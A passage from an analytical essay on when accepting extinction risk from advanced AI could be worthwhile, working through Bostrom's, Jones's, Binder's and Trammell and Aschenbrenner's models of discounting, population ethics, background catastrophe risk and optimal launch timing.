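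Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict, even though these numbers seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or slow down technology by decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth about the same, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as losing ten million of those years. He therefore argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom says that a similar analysis of superintelligence "might never get done".

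The argument depends on the length of the delay relative to the length of the future, not on the size of the supercluster, because a delay and an extinction both affect the same future population. If humanity stayed on Earth and lasted just 10,000 years, it would lose at most 0.1% of its future to a ten-year delay, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive today might want a cut of up to seven percentage points for the same delay, since more than 7% of those people would die during it.

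Bostrom compares reaching the stars sooner with reaching them later. If the alternative is never reaching them, the same reasoning can favour accepting a very large risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity could never settle other stars without advanced AI. Refusing AI forever would then forfeit 30% of the expected future, so accepting a 30% risk of extinction would be no worse. Bostrom doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from his premises. The impartial case for caution supports delaying AI, and it supports refusing AI only if humanity would have an equally great future without it.

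He also assumes that future lives would be worth living. If the future were likely to be worse than extinction, his conclusion would reverse. He assumes little or no discounting too, though he says the argument could survive "some degree" of it. At a steady rate of 0.1% a year, an endless future is worth only 1,000 years at today's value, and cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies ten years of delay instead of ten million. At 1% a year, the same cut justifies one year.

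### Patience and the ceiling on utility

In Jones's one-off model, the acceptable risk also falls with the discount rate, provided that AI does not reduce mortality and utility is bounded above. The table shows the acceptable risk for γ = 2. Jones reports the limit of zero and the first and third figures for infinite consumption. The rest are calculated from his formula.

| Effective discount rate | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once |
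|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.55% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Approaching zero | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary 2% growth would bring people close to the utility ceiling within two centuries, so AI would only get them there sooner. If everyone became infinitely rich today, the total undiscounted gain over ordinary growth would be 50 units of utility per person, assuming a constant population. That equals about seven more years of human existence at the ceiling of 7 units a year. Someone who expects humanity to last a million years should therefore accept at most about a 7-in-a-million risk of extinction for that gain.

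Without a ceiling, patience can have the opposite effect. If utility is exactly logarithmic and AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.55% raises the acceptable risk from 36% to 60%. The acceptable risk approaches 80% as the discount rate approaches zero. A patient chooser gives more weight to later years, when the gap between the two growth paths is larger. This result matters because evidence at today's incomes suggests that γ is near 1, which is the logarithmic case. But 10% growth for 1,000 years would multiply consumption by more than 10⁴⁰, which is not a realistic forecast. If growth on both paths eventually reaches the same physical limits, AI again provides only a head start, and the patient chooser's acceptable risk falls to zero.

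Growiec and Prettner point out that a higher discount rate also shrinks the benefits of growth, so impatience is not always a reason to accept a danger that arrives late.

### Extinction as a reason for impatience

Many philosophers think that people's welfare matters just as much if they live later. These philosophers still have one reason to discount future welfare, because later people may never exist. *The Paradox of Doom* calculates the discount for different kinds of chooser. Let m be the yearly chance that an individual dies of ordinary causes and M the yearly background extinction risk. Someone who cares only about themselves gives next year a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event would end their life. In a population of constant size, someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves gives it a weight of 1 − M, because births make up for ordinary deaths.

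If m is 1% and people raise their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1%, the selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.1% to 2%, while the altruist's rises tenfold. The paper also considers a "selfish gene", which falls between the two because a child carries only half of a parent's genes.

The paradox is that people who recognise a greater danger of extinction care less about the distant future, and so have less reason to pay to prevent extinction. On this account, warnings about AI could backfire. The paper allows one exception. People who believe a particular measure will work, such as a pause or a line of safety research, can approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time.

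The exception covers many cases. In the altruist's case, humanity's expected future is 1/M years, or 1,000 years if M is 0.1% and 100 if M is 1%. Removing one percentage point of a one-off risk is therefore worth a tenth as much when M is 1%, but a measure that permanently halves M doubles the expected future in both cases. The paradox also applies more to a continuing danger than to a transition. If AI brings a 10% risk on arrival and no danger afterwards, everything after the launch becomes 10% less likely, but people who survive it are no less patient.

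The mechanism seems a fairly weak explanation of why governments neglect extinction risk. The paper cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discount the future at about 33% a year on average, and macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. Few people believe the yearly chance of extinction is anywhere near either figure, so most impatience must have other causes.

### Longer lives or more people?

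When AI also halves mortality, greater patience raises the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model instead of lowering it. He lowers the discount rate net of births, ρ − b, from 1% to −0.45%, which corresponds to a birth rate of 1% and a discount rate of 0.55%. With infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2% when risk aversion γ is 2, and from 26.9% to 91.0% when γ is 3. He concludes that a long-term perspective can make huge extinction risks worth bearing.

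This happens because of how mortality enters his welfare sum:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt, where N(t) = N₀e^((b−m)t)

The sum covers everyone alive in each year, and mortality affects it only through population size, N. One person who lives for 200 years counts the same as two people who live for 100 years each, one after the other. If deaths fall by half and the birth rate stays at 1%, the population grows by 0.5% a year, making it 65% larger after a century and about 150 times larger after a millennium. A patient planner accepts the risk mostly for the sake of these extra people.

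Jones anticipates the objection that his result depends on endless population growth. In his second example, the same number of people are born each year, live for a fixed time and enjoy a constant level of utility, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespan then doubles the population once and for all, and a utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve this. He takes this to show that permanent population growth isn't important to the result. But the utilitarian accepts so much risk only because the population still doubles.

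If births fall by as much as deaths, the population growth rate b − m doesn't change, so longer life adds nothing to the sum and the acceptable risk for 10% growth with γ = 2 goes back to 4.9%. If b is set to zero instead, the sum includes only people alive at the start, and the formula becomes a person-affecting evaluation. With no discounting and no gain from consumption, it reduces to 1 − m₁/m₀, which is the rule behind Bostrom's 97%. Both cases follow from Jones's formula, but he doesn't discuss them.

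The table compares all four cases for γ = 2 and 10% growth, assuming that mortality halves. The 29.0% and 50% figures are Jones's, and the others are calculated from his assumptions.

| What happens to births | ρ = 2% | ρ close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate stays the same, population keeps growing | 29.0% | Any risk short of certainty |
| Number of births stays the same, population doubles | 21% | 50% |
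| Births fall with deaths, population stays the same | 4.9% | 0% |
| People born later don't count | 22% | 52% |

Over a long enough period, a fixed population is probably the most realistic case, because land, energy and other resources will limit how many people can live at once. Bostrom's estimate for the supercluster uses such a limit, the number of people a star can support. With a fixed population, lower mortality would mean fewer people in total, each living longer.

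Longer lives could still be better lives. People would spend a smaller share of their years in childhood or frailty, keep their skills for longer and lose fewer of the people they love. If this made every year of life 10% better for good, and humanity could never achieve it without AI, even a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of about 9%, because the benefit would last as long as humanity does. But if ordinary medicine would reach the same point in a few centuries, AI would only bring the improvement sooner, and the acceptable risk would again fall to zero as the discount rate does.

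### Averages and critical levels

Some people reject the assumption that a larger population is better. One alternative is to care about average welfare. *The Paradox of Doom* includes a parameter that ranges from total welfare to average welfare in each period, under which population size has no effect. With Jones's numbers and a 2% discount rate, the average version gives an acceptable risk of 4.9% whether or not AI halves mortality. Halving mortality also makes no difference to the acceptable risk when the population is held fixed.

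Averaging over whole lives gives a very different answer, because a life twice as long can contain twice as much welfare. Suppose past lives were on average a third as good as future lives would be without AI, and AI would double the welfare of each future life. If humanity survives for a long time, with or without AI, future people will greatly outnumber past ones and determine the average. The acceptable extinction risk is then 60%. An average view may therefore support a large gamble if it averages over lives, although it supports caution if it averages over moments.

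Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would also make the value of preventing extinction today depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant. This is known as the Egyptology objection.

On critical-level views, adding a person makes the world better only if their welfare is above some positive threshold. This makes extinction less bad, but only slightly in Jones's model, where the average American today has a utility of 6 a year and utility cannot exceed 7. With a constant population and a 2% discount rate, counting people born later only for their utility above 3 would raise the acceptable extinction risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to 5.7%. If the threshold were above 7, every new life would count as a loss, and if the future were long, extinction would look like an improvement. People who find a threshold attractive usually have a much lower one in mind.

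### A ceiling on total welfare

A chooser could also accept that more people are better but limit how much better. Suppose all future generations together can never count for more than C times as much as everyone alive today. About 0.8% of living people would die during a one-year delay. Assuming AI would have saved them all, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than 0.8/(1 + C) percentage points. That threshold is 0.4 points if C is 1, 0.07 if C is 10 and 0.008 if C is 100. Without a limit, and with a future of a billion years, a ten-millionth of a point would be enough. With a limit, future generations still have a large influence on the decision, but they don't make the interests of living people irrelevant.

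A ceiling matters even more in a choice between launching AI and refusing it for good. One function with a ceiling is 1 − exp(−T/1,000), where T is how many years humanity lasts at its present size (a larger population counts as extra years). If people could expect 5,000 years without AI, they would already have 99.3% of the maximum, so an extinction risk above 0.7% would be too high even for a chance to fill the supercluster. If they could expect only 500 years, the acceptable risk would be 61%. Without a ceiling, the acceptable risk would be close to 100% in both cases.

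Bostrom argued in 2003 that his conclusion would still hold on views of this kind. Some goods, such as diversity, might add less and less value as the population grew, but the stakes would remain astronomical if any significant part of what is good kept adding up across people. That is a fair reply to someone who limits only some values, but it doesn't work against someone who limits the total. However, limiting the total faces a version of the Egyptology objection. If past people or distant aliens count towards the limit, their existence makes humanity's survival less important.

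### Would AI successors count?

The impartial argument usually assumes that nothing of value follows if AI kills everyone, but the AI might then fill the galaxies with its own systems. Bostrom defined existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include those systems. His larger estimate of 10²⁹ lives a second also counts simulated minds, so anyone who relies on it can't dismiss AI successors merely because they aren't biological.

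Very capable AI successors might still have no conscious experience or welfare, and an unconscious civilisation might be worth nothing. Successors could also suffer, or care only about things with no value.

If the successors' future had some value, the case for delay would weaken only slowly. With a future of a billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay if the successors' future is worth nothing, five million if it is worth half as much as a human one, and 100,000 if it is worth 99% as much. The impartial case for safety therefore fails only if their future would be almost exactly as good as ours or better. If it would be better, a strict total utilitarian should see human extinction as a gain, and most people would probably reject total utilitarianism before accepting that.

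### Very long lives for people alive now

The stakes can also be astronomical for people who already exist. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that most of what matters for some living people's own welfare may lie in the far future, because they might be there to enjoy it. A person who didn't age and kept the 0.13% yearly death rate of a 30-year-old American would live about another 770 years on average. Someone with more than an 8% chance that anti-ageing treatment will work for them therefore has more expected years of life after the next century than during it.

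To get far larger numbers, they turn to uploading, scanning a brain and running it as a computer simulation. A simulation could be copied many times, and they argue that the welfare of all the copies adds up for the original person. If one copy runs for four good years, adding a second that runs for one year shouldn't make things worse for the original. Taking a year from the first copy and giving the second two more then seems to be an improvement. So two copies with three years each are better than one with four, and by the same reasoning a huge number of copies could be enormously good for one person.

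They conclude that people with this outlook should be more willing than other longtermists to take existential risks with AI, because faster progress makes it more likely that life extension will arrive in time for them. How much longer they could live doesn't change how long they should wait, though, because death before the launch and extinction at the launch would each cost them all of those extra years. To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay still has to lower the risk by up to seven percentage points, whether success brings a thousand years of life or a trillion.

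The argument depends on whether distant copies would still matter to the person who exists now. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider the view that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, which weakens as memories fade. If a person keeps 99% of the connection each year, even an endless life is worth only 99 years to them today. If they otherwise valued every year equally and had 40 years left, they would accept up to a 67% risk of death for immortality. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that a single long life could have the overwhelming importance they describe only if people kept about 99.9999% of the connection each year.

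## What if AI also lowers the risk of pandemics, war and other catastrophes?

Even without advanced AI, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might kill everyone, and advanced AI might make either less likely. The comparison so far has left this out by assuming that people who refuse AI lose wealth, health or time but face no risk of extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. The question is then whether extinction is less likely with advanced AI or without it.

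### When only the chance of survival differs

Suppose that two paths differ only in the chance that humanity survives. Survivors would live equally well on either path, and extinction would be equally bad. If survival has utility S, extinction has utility E, and the chances of survival are p and q, the difference in expected utility is

(p − q) × (S − E)

For anyone who prefers survival, S is greater than E, so the path with the higher chance of survival always has the higher expected utility. Changing γ changes the size of S − E but not its sign. Someone with log utility and someone with γ = 10 would both prefer a 93% chance of survival to an 82% chance. So would someone who distorts probabilities, as long as they still treat a higher probability as better.

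Risk aversion therefore gives no special reason to refuse AI in this case.

In an invented example, the extinction risk without AI is 0.2% a year. Launching AI brings a one-off 5% risk of extinction, after which the yearly risk falls to 0.02%.

| Period | Chance of extinction without AI | Chance of extinction with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 100 years | 18.1% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 years | 86.5% | 22.2% |

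Launching the AI and not launching it are equally dangerous over about 28 years. Someone who wants humanity to survive the next two decades should therefore refuse to launch, while someone who wants it to survive the century should launch, even if both have the same attitude to risk.

Most people care about more than one date. If they discount later years at a rate ρ, and the yearly extinction risk is h, a constant stream of good years is worth 1/(ρ + h) years today. Launching is better as long as the one-off risk is below

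δ* = 1 − (ρ + h₁) / (ρ + h₀)

where h₀ is the yearly risk without AI and h₁ the yearly risk with it. In the example, the acceptable risk is 15% when ρ is 1% and 60% when ρ is 0.1%. With no discounting it is 90%. When AI brought only faster growth and utility had a ceiling, patience made people reject almost any risk. Here it makes them accept more, because lower background risk goes on paying off for as long as humanity lasts.

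A ceiling on the value of humanity's future is still a reason to accept less risk. As with an individual's lifespan, a value curve with a ceiling gives the same cutoffs as discounting, so someone who didn't discount at all could still refuse a risk above 15%. Risk aversion about the length of humanity's future therefore matters even when survivors would live equally well, although risk aversion about consumption doesn't matter in that case.

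If AI also brings growth, γ matters again, but only up to a point. The next table shows results for Jones's one-off model with 10% growth and an effective discount rate of 2%, after adding the example's background risks. Mortality from ordinary causes stays the same.

| γ | Acceptable risk, no background extinction risk | Acceptable risk, background risk falls from 0.2% to 0.02% a year |
|---|---|---|
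| 1 | 36% | 42% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 10% |
| Without limit | 0% | 8% |

The 8% floor exists for the same reason as the 25% floor for longer life. Even a person who gains nothing from extra consumption still benefits from a lower chance of losing everything.

### How large is the background risk?

The result in this example depends mostly on the 0.2%, which nobody can measure. Dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute very little to it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024 draft) cites an estimate that natural dangers would wipe out humanity less than once in 870,000 years. At ρ = 1%, removing such a risk completely would justify a one-off risk of only about 1 in 9,000.

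Estimates of human-made extinction risk vary widely. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change assumed a total extinction risk of 0.1% a year. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, subject experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and nuclear war about 0.5%, or roughly 0.02% a year combined. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put the combined risk at about a twentieth of that. The table shows what these figures imply if AI removes nine-tenths of the background risk.

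| Yearly background extinction risk without AI | Acceptable risk, ρ = 1% | Acceptable risk, ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (the invented example) | 15% | 60% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 8% | 45% |
| 0.02% (experts) | 1.8% | 15% |
| 0.001% (superforecasters) | 0.09% | 0.9% |

People surveyed at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford were much more pessimistic, putting the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19% from all causes and 5% from superintelligent AI. *Differential technological development* uses these figures in a simple model and finds that faster AI progress could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme risks, because the world would spend less time exposed to the non-AI risks. But people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most. In the 2022 tournament, the experts thought AI was about twice as likely to cause extinction as pathogens and nuclear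 war combined, so their figures make it much harder to justify speeding up AI to escape the other dangers.

### When to stop waiting

An AI that is too dangerous to launch this year may be safer in ten years. Binder's 2021 model shows how long to wait if the only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a safe future. Each year of waiting raises the chance that a launch goes well but exposes everyone to another year of background risk. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success has fallen to the level of the background risk.

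Suppose that safety research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year, and that the background risk is 0.1% a year. At a launch risk of 5%, waiting another year removes about half a percentage point of launch risk, which is much more than the background risk during that year. At 1%, waiting removes only 0.1 points, so it no longer helps. In general, if the launch risk falls at a rate k and the yearly background risk is h, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches h/(k + h). With k at 10%, this threshold is about 1% when h is 0.1% and 2% when h is 0.2%.

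In the invented example, the rule implies waiting about nine years for the launch risk to fall from 5% to 2%. The total risk up to and including the launch is then about 3.8% instead of 5%. The gain is modest because the background risk during the wait offsets part of the reduction in launch risk. The rule also ignores people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

If a background risk never falls below some fixed level, extinction is certain in the end, so Binder concludes that people should eventually launch, however dangerous the AI remains. But if the launch risk were stuck at 50% and the background risk at 0.1% a year, the background risk would take nearly 700 years to add up to a 50% chance of extinction. Other technologies or better politics might lower that risk long before then.

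Binder also points out that a government threatened by nuclear war faces more danger than humanity as a whole. If it puts the yearly risk to itself at 1%, under the same rule it should launch once the launch risk falls to 9%. Sharing safety research can therefore raise the overall danger. For example, a new technique that cut the launch risk from 20% to 8% could prompt that government to launch at once, when humanity would do better to wait until the risk reached 1%.

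### Less time in danger

Background risk need not stay constant, because technology can both create dangers and remove them. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (who also runs an AI investment firm) examine how the speed of progress affects the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. In the latest version, from December 2025, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

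Their first argument assumes that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose the world must spend 50 years at a technology level with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, then 50 years at one with a 0.3% risk, before it becomes safe. The total chance of catastrophe is 18%. If everything advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the total falls to 9.5%. People living through the faster version would see the yearly risk triple 25 years sooner and might well conclude that progress was making the world less safe.

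In symbols, with A for the level of technology, Ȧ for its speed and δ(A) for the yearly risk at that level, cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). A higher speed makes every term smaller. If X is infinite, because the world never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and a temporary speed-up does no harm to the chance of survival because there is none. Stopping progress for good makes X infinite, since the yearly risk then stays where it is for ever.

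We can conclude little about the next few decades from this argument. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. The argument also holds only if all technologies speed up together. In their counterexample, technology makes life more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so speeding up technology can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. AI could create that situation if it sped up biology much more than it sped up legislation, international agreements or hospital construction.

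*Safe Stasis Fallacy* sensibly concludes from such arguments that it is a mistake to assume halting technology would keep society as it is, but that standing still is not necessarily more dangerous than progress. People who accept both points can still disagree about whether to speed up technological progress, stop it, or develop protective technologies first.

### Richer societies buy more safety

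The second argument gives a reason to expect that the danger will eventually fall. In the model in their 2024 draft, a planner can use technology to produce as much as possible or give up some consumption to make it safer. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the most that people could consume, x is the share they actually consume, and δ̄, α and β are constants. More advanced technology is more dangerous at a given x, but the planner can offset this by lowering x.

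While people are poor, an extra dollar matters a lot and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the danger rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends a growing share on safety and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have described the same pattern for pollution. The prospect of faster growth also makes the planner more careful now, because it makes the future more valuable.

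How fast the danger falls depends on γ. The table uses their long-run formulas and, for every parameter except γ, the values from their simulation (growth and discounting both at 2%, α = 1 and β = 2).

| γ | Yearly risk in the long run | Can humanity survive indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Settles at 0.2% | No |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | No |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | Yes |
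| 2 | Falls by 0.7% a year | Yes |
| 3 | Falls by 1% a year | Yes |

With log utility the danger falls, but too slowly for the total danger over time to stay finite. High curvature makes people less willing to risk extinction for growth, as in Jones's models, but it also makes a richer society more willing to pay for safety, which is a reason to want growth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they focus on γ above 1 partly because the evidence supports it, but the evidence at today's incomes allows a γ of 1 or slightly less. At γ = 0.8, humanity could expect to last 1,000 years if technology were frozen at a yearly risk of 0.1%, but only 500 years if growth continued and the yearly risk ended up at 0.2%. It would have no chance of lasting forever in either case. Their second argument therefore depends on how curved utility is at incomes that nobody has yet had.

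Even at γ = 1.5, the gain from speed is small. In their simulation, the yearly risk today is 0.1% and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If AI brought this jump, a one-off extinction risk above about 1.1% would outweigh the benefit. A 50-year jump would justify a risk of up to roughly 7%.

The planner in the model also makes the best possible decisions for everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much higher because it should include the output people forgo through regulation, but they accept that policy may be far from ideal. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, raised a related objection in a discussion of the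 paper's 2019 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries don't choose their level of risk together, and that rivalry between them can create danger however rich they become. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons while their people were getting richer. If rivalry is the main source of danger, wealth alone won't reduce the yearly risk.

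### Dangers that come from speed itself

The most worrying risk from AI is probably a transition risk. Growth then has a different effect, because the danger depends on how fast technology advances as well as on its level. Suppose ten new technologies must arrive, and each carries a 1% risk of extinction if they come one a year, for a total risk of about 10%. If they come two a year, three things could happen.

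| Yearly risk when the pace doubles | Total risk from all ten |
|---|---|
| Rises by 41% | 7% |
| Doubles | 10% |
| Quadruples | 18% |

In the middle row, speed makes no difference to the total transition risk, as Jones's models assume. In the last row, the convex case, danger rises more than proportionally with speed. This could happen if developers had too little time to understand one system before the next arrived, or if racing companies skipped tests. Slowing down then lowers the total risk.

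If faster progress lowers the risk from existing dangers but raises the risk from new technologies, there is a pace that minimises the total. Suppose that at today's pace existing dangers will add up to a 10% risk before people become safe, and new technologies will add 2.5%. If doubling the pace halves the first risk and doubles the second, the total falls from 12.5% now to 10% at twice the pace, then returns to 12.5% at four times the pace. If existing dangers instead contribute 2.5% and new technologies 10%, the safest pace is half of today's.

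The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the December 2025 paper's claim that, because of existing dangers, the safest growth rate is always above zero. 2PM concludes that slowing down usually makes a civilisation less safe, and advises executives to outrun risk. That goes further than the quoted claim, since the safest rate could be above zero and still well below the current one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing about strict regulation sooner.

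Policy can also help in the convex case, where danger rises more than in proportion to speed. A planner who is already paying for safety will spend more as progress speeds up, so faster progress can still lower the total risk. In the model, danger is proportional to speed raised to some power, and this result holds if that power is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2, the limit is 5 for γ = 1.5, 3 for γ = 2 and 2 for γ = 3. Greater curvature (a higher γ) makes the condition harder to meet, because each further cut in consumption is more painful and the planner reacts less to the extra danger. The result also assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once, which is true of testing sewage for new viruses but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory needs.

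### Does the dangerous period end?

This matters far more if humanity is passing through a dangerous period that will end, often called the "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there is enough reason to believe this. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward* argues that preventing extinction has astronomical value only if risk is high now and will soon fall to a very low level and stay there (summarised in Harris 2023, *Summary*).

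If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. The gain would still be one century if the risk per century were higher or lower. Later centuries might be much better than this one, but *Summary* weighs that growth in value against the accumulating risk of extinction, and on current estimates of the risk the extra value is modest.

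The objection also weakens the case for accepting a risk from AI to escape other dangers. In the invented example, AI permanently lowered the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.02%. The table shows the acceptable one-off risk if the yearly risk instead returns to 0.2% after a century, perhaps because someone develops a new weapon.

| Discount rate (ρ) | Danger stays low for ever | Danger returns after a century |
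|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 15% |
| 1% | 15% | 10% |

The difference hardly matters to impatient people, but it removes most of a patient person's willingness to gamble. An AI that could prevent each new danger as it arose might keep the risk low for good, but it would presumably need lasting powers of surveillance and control, which many people would consider dangerous in themselves.

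Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to Thorstad that rising wealth is a reason to expect the danger to fall. Earlier writers on the time of perils had not given a reason, so this answers the complaint that people merely assert that the danger will fall. But the argument is only as good as the model's assumptions about γ and policy.

### Has AI made pandemics more or less likely?

There is more evidence so far about AI's effect on pandemics than on the other dangers, and much of it concerns harm. In 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical problem-solving in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own areas. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts that year to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate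 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on that test, which o3 already appeared to do. The experts thought safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would lower the figure to 0.4%.

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, and newer models may help more.

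AI also helps defenders. Researchers at Stanford used a team of AI agents to design small antibodies against recent Covid variants, and two of the 92 designs bound better to the new variants in laboratory tests. But designing a treatment is rarely the slow part. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, 11 months before American regulators authorised it. Defenders need trials, factories and public trust, and attackers don't, so AI could help attackers before it helps defenders.

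In the invented example, if the yearly extinction risk doubled to 0.4% for the first ten years after launch and only then fell to 0.02%, the AI path would take about 50 years instead of 28 to become the safer one. But refusing more advanced AI would not take away the models that people already have, so some of this danger exists on both paths.

Most pandemics would also fall far short of extinction, so lowering their risk works like lowering ordinary mortality. If AI prevented pandemics that would otherwise kill 2% of people about once a century, it would cut average yearly mortality by 0.02 percentage points. In Jones's model with γ = 2 or 3, that justifies accepting about one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

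In 2023, the economist Matt Clancy asked whether the benefits of science as a whole outweigh the biological danger it creates. He considered pausing all science for a year, which would delay dangerous new capabilities but also new medicines and higher incomes. He found that the benefits of science exceeded the expected harm on most assumptions, but that a high estimate of extinction risk combined with a large weight on the distant future could reverse this.

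Jones's one-off model gives a similar answer. Suppose that science provides half of ordinary 2% growth, so that pausing it for a year leaves people 1% poorer for good. As before, with γ = 2, the pause is worthwhile only if it removes an extinction risk of at least 0.08%. The tournament experts' forecast for engineered pathogens works out at about 0.013% a year, which is too low. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the threshold falls to 0.007% and the pause becomes worthwhile. The calculation leaves out the lost medicines and assumes that the pause shortens the dangerous period by a year. If ending the danger also depends on science, the pause mostly delays the whole period by a year and reduces the risk very little.

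### Several catastrophes at once

Adding up what people would pay to prevent each catastrophe does not give the value of AI's protection against all of them. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed this in 2015 for catastrophes that cut everyone's consumption by some proportion instead of killing everyone. The sum is wrong because preventing one catastrophe changes how much people have left to spend and how much they stand to lose from the others.

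Suppose that there are five such catastrophes and γ is 2. People would permanently give up 20% of their consumption to prevent any one of them, and preventing each costs 15% of remaining consumption, so every project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. But people would give up only 56% to prevent all five, rather than the 100% implied by adding up the separate amounts. Paying for all five would leave them with 44% of their consumption and make them slightly worse off than if they had prevented none. The best choice is to prevent two.

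One reason to value an AI that could deal with many threats is that we would pay once instead of paying separately to address each threat. Spending on AI safety also competes with spending on vaccines and arms control.

Extinction risks interact differently, because ending one, with or without AI, raises the value of ending the next. Suppose that pandemics and war each carry a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, and ρ is 0.1%. An AI that ended only the risk from pandemics would be worth a one-off extinction risk of up to 33%. If people had already found another way to end the risk from war, the same AI would be worth a risk of up to 50%, because a world safe from war has a longer future to protect. Ending a danger also raises what people would lose if the AI killed them. If both dangers were already gone, no one-off extinction risk would be worth taking on these grounds.

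## When is delay better than going ahead now?

Anyone who would eventually build advanced AI is choosing between launching it now and later. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends mainly on how fast the danger falls in the meantime.

### The best launch date

In Bostrom's simplest timing model, only people alive today count, and they value every year of life equally. They die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch of superintelligence and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. A launch kills everyone with a probability that starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. If the launch comes after t years, a person can expect to live for

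E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years lived after a success.

Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p, and people consider waiting one more year. Waiting removes about r × p of the risk. But a share m₀ of people die during that year, and they lose a long life if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − p. The others gain a year of ordinary life, which is worth m₁ as a share of the long life to come. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two sides are equal:

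r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

This gives a launch risk of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The time the risk takes to fall that far is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the initial risk is already below that level, the best time to launch is now. This follows the same logic as Binder's rule, with ordinary deaths in place of background extinction risk.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. That takes a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%. If it starts below 19%, delay is not justified.

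Slower safety progress can mean a longer or a shorter wait. For this chooser, with an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is about nine years if the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year, but only four years if it falls by 50% a year, because the risk soon becomes small. If it falls by 2% a year, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk too slowly. Bostrom concludes that delays of more than ten years make sense only when the initial risk is very high and progress is fairly slow.

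### Too many deaths

A yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, is roughly that of Americans in their early seventies. In a world of about 8 billion people, it would mean more than 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own count of daily deaths puts the actual figure at about 62 million, or 0.76%.

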